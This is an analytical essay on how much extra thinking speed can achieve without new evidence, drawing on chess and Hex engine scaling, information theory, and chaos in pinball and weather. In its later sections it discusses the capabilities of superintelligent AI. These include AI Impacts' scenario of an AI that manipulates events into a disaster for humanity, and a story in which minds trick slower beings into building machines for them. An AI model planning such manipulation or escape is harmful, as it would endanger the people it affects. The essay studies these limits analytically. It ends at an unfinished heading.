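Better choices about what to examine can help more than extra speed. Stockfish 17 examined 3,634 positions to look 10 half-moves ahead from the starting position in chess, and about 9.1 million to look 32 ahead. Each further half-move multiplied its work by about 1.43, compared with about 35 if it had examined every legal move, because it skips nearly all of them. At that rate, a million-fold speed-up would add about 39 half-moves of depth. Stockfish 10 needed about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish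 17 to reach a depth of 49. These depths are only nominal, since a program that skips more moves can miss more.

Other problems are all-or-nothing. A reasoner searching for a proof gets no result until it finds one. Suppose a proof takes 10¹² steps to find and the reasoner has time for 10⁷. A million-fold speed-up gives it time for 10¹³ steps, which is enough to find the proof. If the proof takes 10¹⁴ steps, the reasoner still fails.

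The slope rule fails here because the slope is zero from the start, so the reasoner would give up at once. Instead, it has to consider the chance that the next stretch of thought will contain the answer. Usually it doesn't know how long the search will take. Suppose the answer is equally likely to lie in any of the twenty factors of ten between 10³ and 10²³ steps. With 10⁹ steps, the reasoner has a 30% chance of finding it. A million times as many steps, 10¹⁵, raises the chance to 60%, and another factor of a million raises it to 90%. Each problem is still all or nothing, but across many such problems the returns grow with the logarithm of speed.

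### Evidence from Hex

Game programs are good for testing these shapes, because researchers can vary a program's thinking time and hold everything else fixed. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, includes a small version of the experiment as an exercise, in which readers play a chess program against a copy of itself with half the thinking time and see how the rating changes.

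The usual measure is the Elo rating, which predicts the score between two players from the difference in their ratings, counting a draw as half a win. A player rated 100 points higher should score 64%, 200 points higher 76%, and 400 points higher 91%.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, in which a network learns by playing against itself, using a search of possible continuations to improve its moves. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

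Over most of the range, ten times as much training computation added about 500 points, and a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found the same straight line in Connect Four and Pentago, up to the point where the programs played optimally. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the slope in Hex was also the same for every board size.

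Those results concern training. Jones also varied how much a finished network searches at each move, from 1 position to 512. Its rating rose slowly at first, then steeply, then levelled off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) refitted Jones's data for one network that had always trained with a 64-position search, so all the variation in the fitted data came from thinking time during play. Jones found that training and search could substitute for each other. Ten times as much training made up for about a fifteenfold cut in search, until the search was down to a single position.

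Jones points out that a toy contest gives the same two-in-three result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability 2/3.

This contest also shows that a player's rating can keep rising after the quality of its numbers has almost stopped improving. Let the numbers lie between 0 and 1. The best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so the shortfall from the ceiling is 1/(n + 1), as in the planning example when n is large. A player with 100 draws averages 0.990. With a million times as many draws it averages 0.99999999, an improvement of less than 0.01, yet it would lose to its slower self only about once in a million games. Each doubling of the draws adds 120 rating points, however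 many there already are. A company choosing a contract on its own gains almost nothing from the last decimal places, but they can decide the outcome when it bids against rivals and the best bid takes everything.

### Evidence from chess

Chess programs gain less from doubling their thinking time when they already have more of it. In 2018, rebel13.nl's *Experiments* reported matches between two copies of Stockfish 9, one with twice as much time as the other. The extra time was worth 109 rating points when the slower-thinking copy had 15 seconds for 40 moves, 66 when it had 2 minutes, and 45 when it had 20 minutes. The matches at the longest times had only 100 games each, and Stockfish's developers warn that accurate measurement at this level usually takes tens of thousands.

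Stockfish's developers tested the value of extra time by playing Stockfish 17, with 10 seconds a game plus a small allowance per move, against Stockfish 14 with between one and eight times as long. Multiplying Stockfish 14's time by eight turned a deficit of 165 rating points into a lead of 18, a gain of about 61 points per doubling. When Stockfish 17 had a minute a game, the same eightfold increase was worth only 118 points, or 39 per doubling. With a different set of opening positions, from which many more pairs of games ended level, the gain per doubling was 41 points at the shorter time limit and 21 at the longer one.

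More recent work on other programs shows a similar decline. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, built a small AlphaZero-style program and measured its rating at different amounts of search:

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

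The first hundred searches were worth as much as the next thousandfold increase. The difference between the last two gains is within the margin of error, because each match had only 100 games. Braun also ran more searches in parallel at the two highest settings, which can make the search worse.

Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, tested a program called Obscuro at Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to. Obscuro had beaten the top-ranked human player 16–4. Zhang and Sandholm played versions of it against each other that differed only in thinking time, with 10,000 games for each doubling from a sixteenth of a second per move up to 16 seconds. The version with twice the time scored about 56.5% in the first three matches, 54% in the next two, and about 52.3% in the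 last three, so the gain per doubling fell from about 45 Elo points to about 16. The last three doublings gave almost equal gains, as logarithmic returns would predict, but they cover only an eightfold increase in thinking time.

In ordinary chess, part of the decline is due to draws. Two very strong players rarely make mistakes large enough to lose, and better thinking can't turn a drawn position into a win unless the opponent errs. In the Stockfish 9 matches, the share of draws rose from 55% at the fastest setting to 67% at the slowest. Stronger programs also gain less from extra time. At 5 seconds a game, 20% more time added 38 points for Stockfish 7 but about 25 for Stockfish 15. In the ratings from Computer Chess Index (2026), going from the short to the very long time setting added 314 points for Stockfish 9 but only 112 for Stockfish 18.

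The gain from a million-fold speed-up, or about twenty doublings, has to be extrapolated. If Stockfish 14 kept gaining 39 points per doubling, it would gain about 780 points and score about 99% against its slower self. If the gain per doubling kept shrinking at the rate seen between its two tests, the total would be about 240 points, for a score of about 80%. The second estimate fits the pattern in the data better, but it rests on only two measurements. Stockfish 19, the current version, is up to 44 points stronger than Stockfish 18, which is about what Stockfish 14 gained from doubling its thinking time in its longer games.

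*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that playing strength in Go on a small 9×9 board was still rising as the number of simulations per move increased. Search time was proportional to the number of simulations, so faster search would allow proportionally more simulations in the same time.

More search can also make a program play worse. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one of its pieces. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, plays better as it examines more positions, but only up to about 800 per move when it starts without its queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond those limits it plays more like the strongest programs at ordinary chess, which are worse at giving odds. The likely reason is that ordinary search assumes an opponent who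 will answer every move well. A program without its queen will lose to such an opponent whatever it does, but its best chance against a human is to set problems that the human may get wrong. Longer search makes its evaluations more accurate for play against the perfect opponent, which doesn't help it find those problems. A search modified for odds chess won 57.8% of its games without a queen when examining 800 positions per move, compared with 35.3% for the standard search using about the same amount of computation.

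## What can thinking never supply when no new information comes in?

The information ceiling is the best expected payoff that the available evidence allows. In the example of the safe option and the risky plan, it is 0.625. The table compares it with the payoffs for a reasoner that doesn't think and for one that knows the outcome. Uᵢ is again the actual payoff of option i, and p is the success rate that the reasoner's model implies.

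| What the reasoner knows when it chooses | Formula | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only its starting beliefs | maxᵢ 𝔼[Uᵢ] | 0.5 |
| The exact success rate | 𝔼[ maxᵢ 𝔼[Uᵢ given p] ] | 0.625 |
| Whether the plan will succeed | 𝔼[ maxᵢ Uᵢ ] | 0.75 |

Thinking can raise the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.625, but it can't add the remaining 0.125 that would come from knowing the outcome. Suppose the reasoner has run its model so many times that it knows the plan's success rate is 0.7. It chooses the plan and expects 0.7. If it knew the outcome in advance, it would switch to the safe option the three times in ten that the plan fails, and it would expect 0.85. The difference is 0.15 because each of those failures yields 0.5 less than the safe option. Further runs of the model can't close this gap, since they would only confirm that the rate is 0.7.

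At a rate of 0.3 the reasoner also loses 0.15, this time by turning down a plan that would have worked three times in ten. The loss is largest, at 0.25, when the rate is 0.5, and it is zero when, under the model, success or failure is certain. The average loss over all rates is 0.125.

### Processing adds no information

Information theory has a general result of this kind. The theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. H(X) is the uncertainty about some fact X, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the evidence Y. The difference between them, the mutual information I(X;Y), is how much an ideal reasoner learns about X from Y on average.

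Xie, in *Lecture 4*, part of a university course on information theory, proves the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here Z can be anything the reasoner computes from the evidence. The lecture states the result as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The proof is to count, in two ways, the information that Y and Z together carry about X. Starting with Y gives I(X;Y), and Z then adds nothing, because it depends on X only through Y. Starting with Z gives I(X;Z) plus whatever Y adds, which can't be negative. The totals are equal, so I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;Y).

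Suppose half the parts a factory makes are faulty, and a sensor labels each part correctly 90% of the time. An inspector has 1 bit of uncertainty about a part before the reading and 0.47 bits after it, so the reading provides 0.53 bits of information. If the sensor labels a part faulty, the inspector can be 90% sure that it is, and thinking about the label for a thousand years won't change that. A second sensor with independent errors would raise the probability to 98.8% if it also labeled the part faulty, but its reading would be a new observation. Likewise, a language model that reasons at length without looking anything up gets no new observations.

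Processing can also lose information. If a clerk copies the readings and gets one in ten wrong, the copies are right only 82% of the time and carry 0.32 bits. Some processing loses no information, though. Someone estimating a coin's bias can keep only the number of heads, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias.

The uncertainty that remains also sets a minimum error rate. Fano's inequality, which Xie proves in the same lecture, gives a lower limit on the chance of a wrong answer:

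P(error) ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂ m

where m is the number of possible answers. If a safe has 1,024 possible combinations and the evidence leaves 6 bits of uncertainty, anyone who guesses from that evidence will be wrong at least half the time.

These results are about information, while the information ceiling is a limit on payoffs. The ceiling exists because, for any given evidence, some option has the highest expected payoff. A reasoner that sees only that evidence can't do better on average than to choose that option, whatever it computes first.

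### Information that is present but hidden

The data processing inequality treats everything the evidence implies as already known, but a real reasoner doesn't know all of it and can gain a great deal by calculating. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with RSA, a common form of encryption. With unlimited computing, anyone could recover the original text from an encrypted message and the public key. The encrypted and original messages therefore carry the same mutual information about, say, an enemy's plans, even though a person can read only the original.

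Their measure of usable information accounts for this. It starts with a set V of prediction methods that a particular reasoner is able to use. A method assigns probabilities to the possible answers and pays a penalty of −log(the probability it gave to the right one). H_V(Y|X) is the smallest average penalty that any method in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the smallest without X. (Xu and colleagues use X for the evidence and Y for the fact.) The usable information in X about Y is

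I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Suppose an encrypted order says either "attack" or "retreat", with equal probability. A reader who can't decrypt it does no better than 50–50 with or without the message. The penalty is 1 bit either way, so the usable information is zero. After decryption, the penalty falls to zero and the usable information is 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues describe this gain as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, better describes the processing as making existing information more usable without creating new information. The inequality is about mutual information, which decryption doesn't change. If V includes every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. If V is smaller but the reasoner knows how common each answer is, processing can raise usable information at most to the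 level of the mutual information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can be greater in one direction than the other. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but no one knows a fast way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. For a reasoner with limited time, the product therefore carries very little usable information about the primes, though the primes carry plenty about the product. Evidence can also make a model's prediction worse in a single case, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of the measure for individual cases that is negative when this happens.

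Calculation can remove logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. A person who knows the rules of arithmetic may still be unsure whether a certain 50-digit number is prime. The reasoner in the planning example is logically uncertain about the success rate, which its model already determines, and uncertain in the ordinary way about whether the plan will work.

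Standard probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to give probability 1 to everything that follows from its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, traces this complaint back at least to I. J. Good in 1950, and presents an algorithm for assigning probabilities to unproved conjectures, the results of long-running programs, and the like. Good later used the term "dynamic probability" for probabilities that change through thought alone.

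Good also proved, in 1967, that a reasoner offered free evidence before a choice should never expect to do worse by looking at it. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* extends the proof to dynamic probability, where the only new input may be a sudden insight. The proof requires the reasoner to trust a change in its beliefs in advance, whatever causes the change. If it learned that it would end up 80% sure of something, it would be 80% sure now. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who can't do this because he is about to receive a brain parasite that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. A mind that expected to talk itself into errors over a century of solitary thought would fail the same condition, so the theorem would not guarantee it any benefit from thinking.

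The reasoner in the planning example can get as close to 0.625 as it likes, but some reasoners can't reach their information ceiling even with endless time. *Embedded Agency* notes that no computable set of probabilities can agree with every consequence of a sound theory. In a subject as rich as arithmetic, no program will ever finish working out what the starting assumptions imply.

### Similar problems with different ceilings

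If a message is encrypted with a one-time pad, no amount of thinking will let an eavesdropper work it out from the intercepted text alone. The pad is a list of random bits that the sender and receiver share in advance and use once. Suppose the message is a single bit, 1 for attack and 0 for retreat. The sender flips it if the pad's bit is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. An eavesdropper who intercepts a 1 knows that the order was either attack with a pad bit of 0 or retreat with a pad bit of 1. The two pad bits were equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns nothing about the order. With a longer message, trying every possible pad produces every possible message of that length, and nothing in the intercepted text shows which one was sent.

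Xu and colleagues write that perfect secrecy is "(essentially) impossible" against an adversary with unlimited computing. The one-time pad is the exception, but it needs as many secret random bits as the message has bits. Reusing a pad for a second message removes this protection, because an eavesdropper can combine the two intercepted texts so that the pad cancels out, leaving a result that depends only on the messages.

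With RSA, the intercepted text and the public key together determine the message. An eavesdropper who could split the public key into its prime factors could read everything. Only the amount of work this takes protects the message, so a sufficiently fast mind could break the cipher in principle.

The same contrast appears in rock-paper-scissors. If an opponent chooses each move by rolling a die, every move a player can make is equally likely to win, lose or tie, so the player has nothing to work out. If the opponent plays rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, a player who studies a long record of past games will find the habit. Always playing paper then wins half the games and loses a quarter.

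An opponent can also choose moves with a computer program that turns one short random number, called a seed, into a long stream of moves that looks random. Suppose there are about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and a player knows the program and has a record of 40 moves. There are about 12 billion billion possible sequences of 40 moves, so almost certainly only one seed produces the recorded one. The player can find that seed by trying them all, and can then predict every later move.

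| What the reasoner has to guess | Chance of being right before thinking | After unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A one-bit order, one-time pad | 50% | 50% |
| A one-bit order, RSA | 50% | 100% |
| The next move of an opponent with a die | 33% | 33% |
| The next move of an opponent who favours rock | 33% | 50% |
| The next move of an opponent with a seeded program | 33% | 100% |

In chess, the rules and the position on the board determine whether perfect play leads to a win, a draw or a loss. A program could in principle work this out without observing anything else, which is why chess programs can keep improving as they search further. The axioms of mathematics likewise settle every statement that has a proof or a disproof, but some statements have neither.

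Small changes to chess limit what thinking alone can achieve. In Fog of War chess, even a player with unlimited thinking time has to guess where the hidden pieces are. In odds chess, the best move against a person depends on which mistakes that person is likely to make, and the rules don't determine that.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, uses games to compare how much room there is to improve on human skill. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but they are far from perfect at chess, and machines now play it better. In pinball, the group argues, no player, however intelligent, can plan very far ahead.

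### Pinball

In an argument about pinball, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, considers a simplified table with three round discs, perfectly elastic collisions and a ball that never slows down. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the discs for as long as possible. The ball's path follows from simple geometry, so a player who knew its exact starting position could predict every bounce.

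Suppose the player knows the ball's position only to within a small distance d. Two balls that start d apart and move in parallel toward a disc of radius R strike its curved surface at slightly different angles. These angles differ by at least d/R, and reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. After travelling a distance L to the next disc, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With discs 2 cm in radius and a gap of 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5.

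After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than a disc's radius, so one ball can hit the centre of a disc while the other misses it completely. One more bounce makes the error about 12 cm, three times the width of a disc.

Better measurements extend predictions only slowly. With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a player can predict about three bounces. A camera a million times more accurate adds eight or nine. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe this as a logarithmic return, because uncertainty grows exponentially and each tenfold gain in accuracy therefore adds the same amount of prediction time. Faster thinking doesn't help at all, since a slow computer can already do the geometry for three bounces before the ball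 has made them.

Heninger claims that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to fix the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. This seems too strong for something as heavy as a pinball. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, allows an 80-gram ball an error of only about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would put the limit on prediction at about 22 bounces. The surfaces of a real ball and disc consist of vibrating atoms, though, so the atomic scale is a reasonable practical limit. Errors also grow so fast that making the starting position ten million times more precise adds only ten bounces.

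A player can still make statistical predictions after that. Heninger and Johnson point out that the long-run behaviour of a simple chaotic system is often predictable even when its path isn't. A very capable mind might know exactly how often the ball hits each disc and could use those odds for the twentieth bounce, but no amount of thought would improve them.

### Weather

A weather forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and a computer model then calculates how that state will change. *Progress and Prospects in Weather and Climate Modelling* (2020) reports that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of range per decade, so a seven-day forecast is now as accurate as a five-day forecast was twenty years earlier. It attributes the gain to better satellites, better models and better ways of combining satellite data with the models. Because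 these improved together, we can't tell from the overall trend how much each one contributed.

*On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) compares forecasts that start from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, with the ordinary forecasts of the European weather centre, ECMWF. ERA5 uses observations from up to six hours later, which gives its forecasts an advantage of about six hours.

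ECMWF's AI forecasting system shows that better processing can improve forecasts. It starts from the same kind of estimate of the atmosphere as the centre's physics-based model, and *AIFS* (2024) reports improvements of around 10%. AI weather models also need far less computing per forecast than physics-based ones. Their advantage comes from learning how the atmosphere behaves from some 40 years of past weather data. Forecasters already had those records, so the gain came from making better use of old evidence.

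How far such gains can go depends on how errors grow. In ordinary chaos, errors double at a steady rate, so each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by the same amount, as in pinball. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in a fluid with motion on many scales, smaller errors grow faster, so each halving gains less time than the one before. If the first halving adds four days, the second two, the third one and so on, forecasters will never gain more than eight days in total, however often they halve the error. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) quotes Lorenz's conclusion that the time before the forecast fails "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error", and notes that the random motion of molecules becomes important for very small errors.

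Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on forecasts to a different source, a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues. That study found that errors in an early model doubled every five days. A later study found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days, and later experiments with more detailed models reached 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

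Vonich and Hakim then got much further with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, repeating this many times. In 732 forecasts from 2020, the adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and every forecast improved. In a smaller set, calculated more precisely, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

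But the method needs the later weather to find the right starting state, so it shows only that a better starting state could exist. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere, so forecasters at the time couldn't have told the better starting states from the ones they had. Vonich and Hakim also tried adding the average adjustment to every starting state. This corrects only errors that repeat from day to day, and it improved the forecasts by just 1–2%. A correction that varied with the weather might recover more, but most of the 86% seems to have come from the later observations.

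Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. When the two researchers gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, in which case the atmosphere may be predictable for a month or so. But AI weather models don't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found this weakness in four recent models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Vonich and Hakim tested their forecasts against real weather, so the way errors grow inside the model can't explain away their result. However, their version of GraphCast works on a coarse grid, so the result applies only to large-scale patterns.

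Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models are accurate, and fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, because their training data is coarse and leaves out small, fast motions. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained only on occasional snapshots of the slow variables predicted those variables about seven times more accurately than models trained on all the variables at the finest time step. The models trained on the complete data reproduced the rapid error growth, which made their forecasts worse.

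The researchers saw a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for different time steps. Its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, which take 24 times as many calculations. Errors grew more realistically with one-hour steps, but that network also produced too much small-scale variation, which may explain some of the drop. Either way, the extra detail made the forecasts worse, because the models with coarser data had already learned the average effect of the small motions without following each one.

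Nobody yet knows how far ahead large-scale weather can be predicted. Estimates of the limit range from about two weeks to a month or more, and reaching the upper end would require better knowledge of the atmosphere's present state than anyone can now obtain.

### Plans that avoid the unpredictable

A common reply to arguments of this kind is that a capable agent doesn't need to predict chaotic systems, because it can choose plans that work however those systems behave. Heninger's own account of professional pinball supports this. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so the ball spends as little time as possible in the parts of the table where they can't predict its path.

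In the planning example, suppose further thought reveals a new safe option that pays 0.7 instead of 0.5. The reasoner will now choose the risky plan only if the plan's success rate is above 0.7. The reasoner's expected payoff with unlimited thinking rises from 0.625 to 0.745, even though it is no better at predicting whether the plan will succeed. The information ceiling for a whole decision can therefore be much higher than it first appears, because it includes every option that thought could discover. A reasoner with nothing left to learn about its current options may still gain by looking for others.

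This is a good answer to the argument that superintelligent machines would have little advantage because the world is chaotic. AI Impacts also rejects the claim that people with narrow AI tools could match such a machine. Its reasons are that many things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence still gives some advantage when there is chaos. It claims only that each increase in intelligence adds less where chaos is important.

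The reply is weaker when success depends directly on the unpredictable event. An eavesdropper who needs a message encrypted with a one-time pad can't plan around not knowing it, and has to get the information some other way. An opponent may also randomise on purpose, and the only way to do better than break even against the die-rolling player is to find a different game.

Whether a plan allows for corrections also matters. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends in disaster for humanity. The group argues that no intelligence could plan this, because a chaotic process somewhere in the chain would make the next event unpredictable. A plan that can be adjusted along the way can survive such surprises. For example, AI Impacts says that anyone controlling the weather, which people can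 already influence a little by seeding clouds, would have to adjust their actions every day as new uncertainty grew.

People may be partly unpredictable for the same reason. AI Impacts says that some networks of neurons behave chaotically, with errors growing substantially in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original in those respects. It is much less sure how much this affects behaviour. Other parts of the brain may not be chaotic, and chaotic parts can still have predictable averages. Predicting whether a friend will accept a job doesn't require predicting each of their neurons. The limit matters more for a plan that depends on an exact sequence of words and reactions, with no chance to listen and respond.

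Listening and responding, like adjusting daily to the weather, require new observations. Without them, an agent must choose its whole plan in advance, so it can use only plans that need no correction. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person could receive new weather data every day, but it would experience about 2,700 years between updates.

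## How much can be learned from evidence already in hand?

The information ceiling limits a reasoner in practice only if the reasoner is already close to it. A faster mind could add little to weather forecasting if forecasters had already extracted nearly all the information in today's measurements, but it could add a great deal if they had extracted only a thousandth of it. People disagree about which case better describes human science.

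Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, argues that people learn only a small fraction of what is possible from the evidence they have. His 2008 short story *That Alien Message* takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second. People record each change as a bit. The changes stop after about seven weeks and 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte. The bits form a picture with 256 rows and 512 columns.

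After ten years of analysis, two main theories remain. One is that the picture is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. Then a second picture arrives, which fits the projection theory but none of the leading versions of the automaton theory. The third picture, ten years later, shows how the objects accelerate and forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the next three look as expected.

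The pictures are frames of a video from another universe, whose inhabitants think very slowly. People work out the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the alien internet and trick an alien into mixing chemicals that build machines for humans. This takes half a billion years on Earth but three days for the aliens, so people think roughly 60 billion times faster than they do.

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be actively considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass.

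### From bits to a theory

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data can teach only so much. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Repeating data adds nothing, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. But he argues that the limit is far higher than people imagine. Twenty bits can single out one possibility in a million. The 4.2 million bits of the first alien picture could in principle single out one possibility from a set whose size is a number about 1.3 million digits long.

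The same arithmetic applies to the apple. A webcam frame with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel has about 7.4 million bits. Most pixels resemble their neighbours, so the frame can be compressed. If each frame compresses to 400,000 bits, three frames provide at most 1.2 million bits.

The less plausible a theory is at the start, the more bits of evidence it takes to identify it. Yudkowsky's standard is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. It gives a hypothesis whose shortest program is L bits long a starting weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. If general relativity took 10,000 bits to write as a program (Yudkowsky gives no figure), the data would have to supply about 10,000 bits in its favour, less than 1% of what the three frames could hold.

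To compare two hypotheses, A and B, the method combines their lengths with how well each predicts the data, D:

log₂(odds of A over B) = (L_B − L_A) + log₂( P(D|A) / P(D|B) )

The first term favours the shorter program, and the second favours the hypothesis that gave the observed data the higher probability. If A is 1,000 bits longer than B, it must make the data 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable than B does for the two hypotheses to end up equally probable.

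No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because it would have to consider every possible program. Yudkowsky uses it only to show how high the limit is on what can be learned from evidence. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to that limit.

The argument for the apple is weakest on the second term, because a million bits of video can favour general relativity over a rival theory only to the extent that the two predict different video.

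### What a falling apple can show

About fifteen years after the story came out, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued that the claim about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. He agrees that a superintelligence would learn an enormous amount from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the centre of the red patch shifts more than its edges, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. With a third frame, the machine can detect acceleration. But once it knows that the apple speeds up at a constant rate, it can predict the next frame, so frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

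Many theories predict the same constant acceleration. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, the camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. The true explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

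Two falling apples look like evidence that objects don't attract each other, because they fall side by side without visibly moving closer. By Newton's law they do attract each other, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls on it. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure the attraction between objects on Earth.

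The video also could not show how gravity changes with distance. As an apple falls one metre, it gets closer to the centre of the Earth, so Newton's law predicts a slightly stronger pull, which makes the apple fall about 50 nanometres further. If one webcam pixel covers a millimetre, that is 1/20,000 of a pixel. Relativity's corrections to Newton near the Earth are smaller still, around one part in a billion.

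The shape of the bent grass depends on its weight, its stiffness and the structure of its cells, and the camera measures none of these separately. Some readers suggested that the machine could learn more from how a lens bends different colours of light. titotal replies that even with the full spectrum, the machine would still need to know about temperature to interpret it.

A defender of Yudkowsky could object that a constant downward force doesn't explain why there are apples. The shortest program that produces the whole video might be the actual laws of physics plus a note of where to look, since those laws eventually produce apples, grass and webcams. titotal answers that a simulated apple can follow any laws its programmer chooses. The images of an apple and of grass in his post came from computer graphics that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. He adds that the makers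 of a simulation would not waste computing power on relativity. That argument is weaker against Solomonoff induction, which penalises long programs but not slow ones. Nobody can search all the programs to find the shortest. But the objection also assumes that the shortest program includes relativity, and nothing visible in the video requires it.

### Raising a hypothesis and confirming it

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "hypothesis". titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that after three frames the machine would think Newton's law very likely, and that after one frame of an apple and one of grass it would think general relativity reasonably likely. He admits a weaker reading, in which the machine merely invents the equations while exploring mathematics. He points out that a monkey at a typewriter could also write them down without having deduced anything.

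For an ideal reasoner, the weaker reading is trivially true. Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory some weight before any data arrive, so relativity is a hypothesis before the first frame. But if a constant force fits the frames equally well, and relativity takes 1,000 more bits to specify, the odds against relativity stay at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. At those odds, no decision could sensibly depend on relativity until more evidence arrived.

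For a reasoner with limited computing, thinking of the right theory is an achievement. Yudkowsky notes that Bernhard Riemann had invented the curved geometry that general relativity uses before Einstein needed it. A mind with centuries to think between frames could list many theories that fit and work out where their predictions differ. It would then know what to look for next, but it would still need those observations to tell which theory is right.

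The story supports this. Ten years of work by brilliant people did not settle whether the first picture was a projection or an automaton, but a second picture did. Groups of students who saw only the first 32 rows came up with the same two theories, so the other seven-eighths of the picture was not needed to find them. Millennia later, people still do not fully know the aliens' physics, and they learn a great deal from the experiments in alien research papers when they get access to them.

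titotal also concedes a lot. He thinks that an AI could find the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experimental results, and that no real AI would be limited to two or three frames. An AI trained on scientific writing already has the results of centuries of careful measurement. The practical question is therefore how much people have missed in their own records.

### The eclipse of 1919

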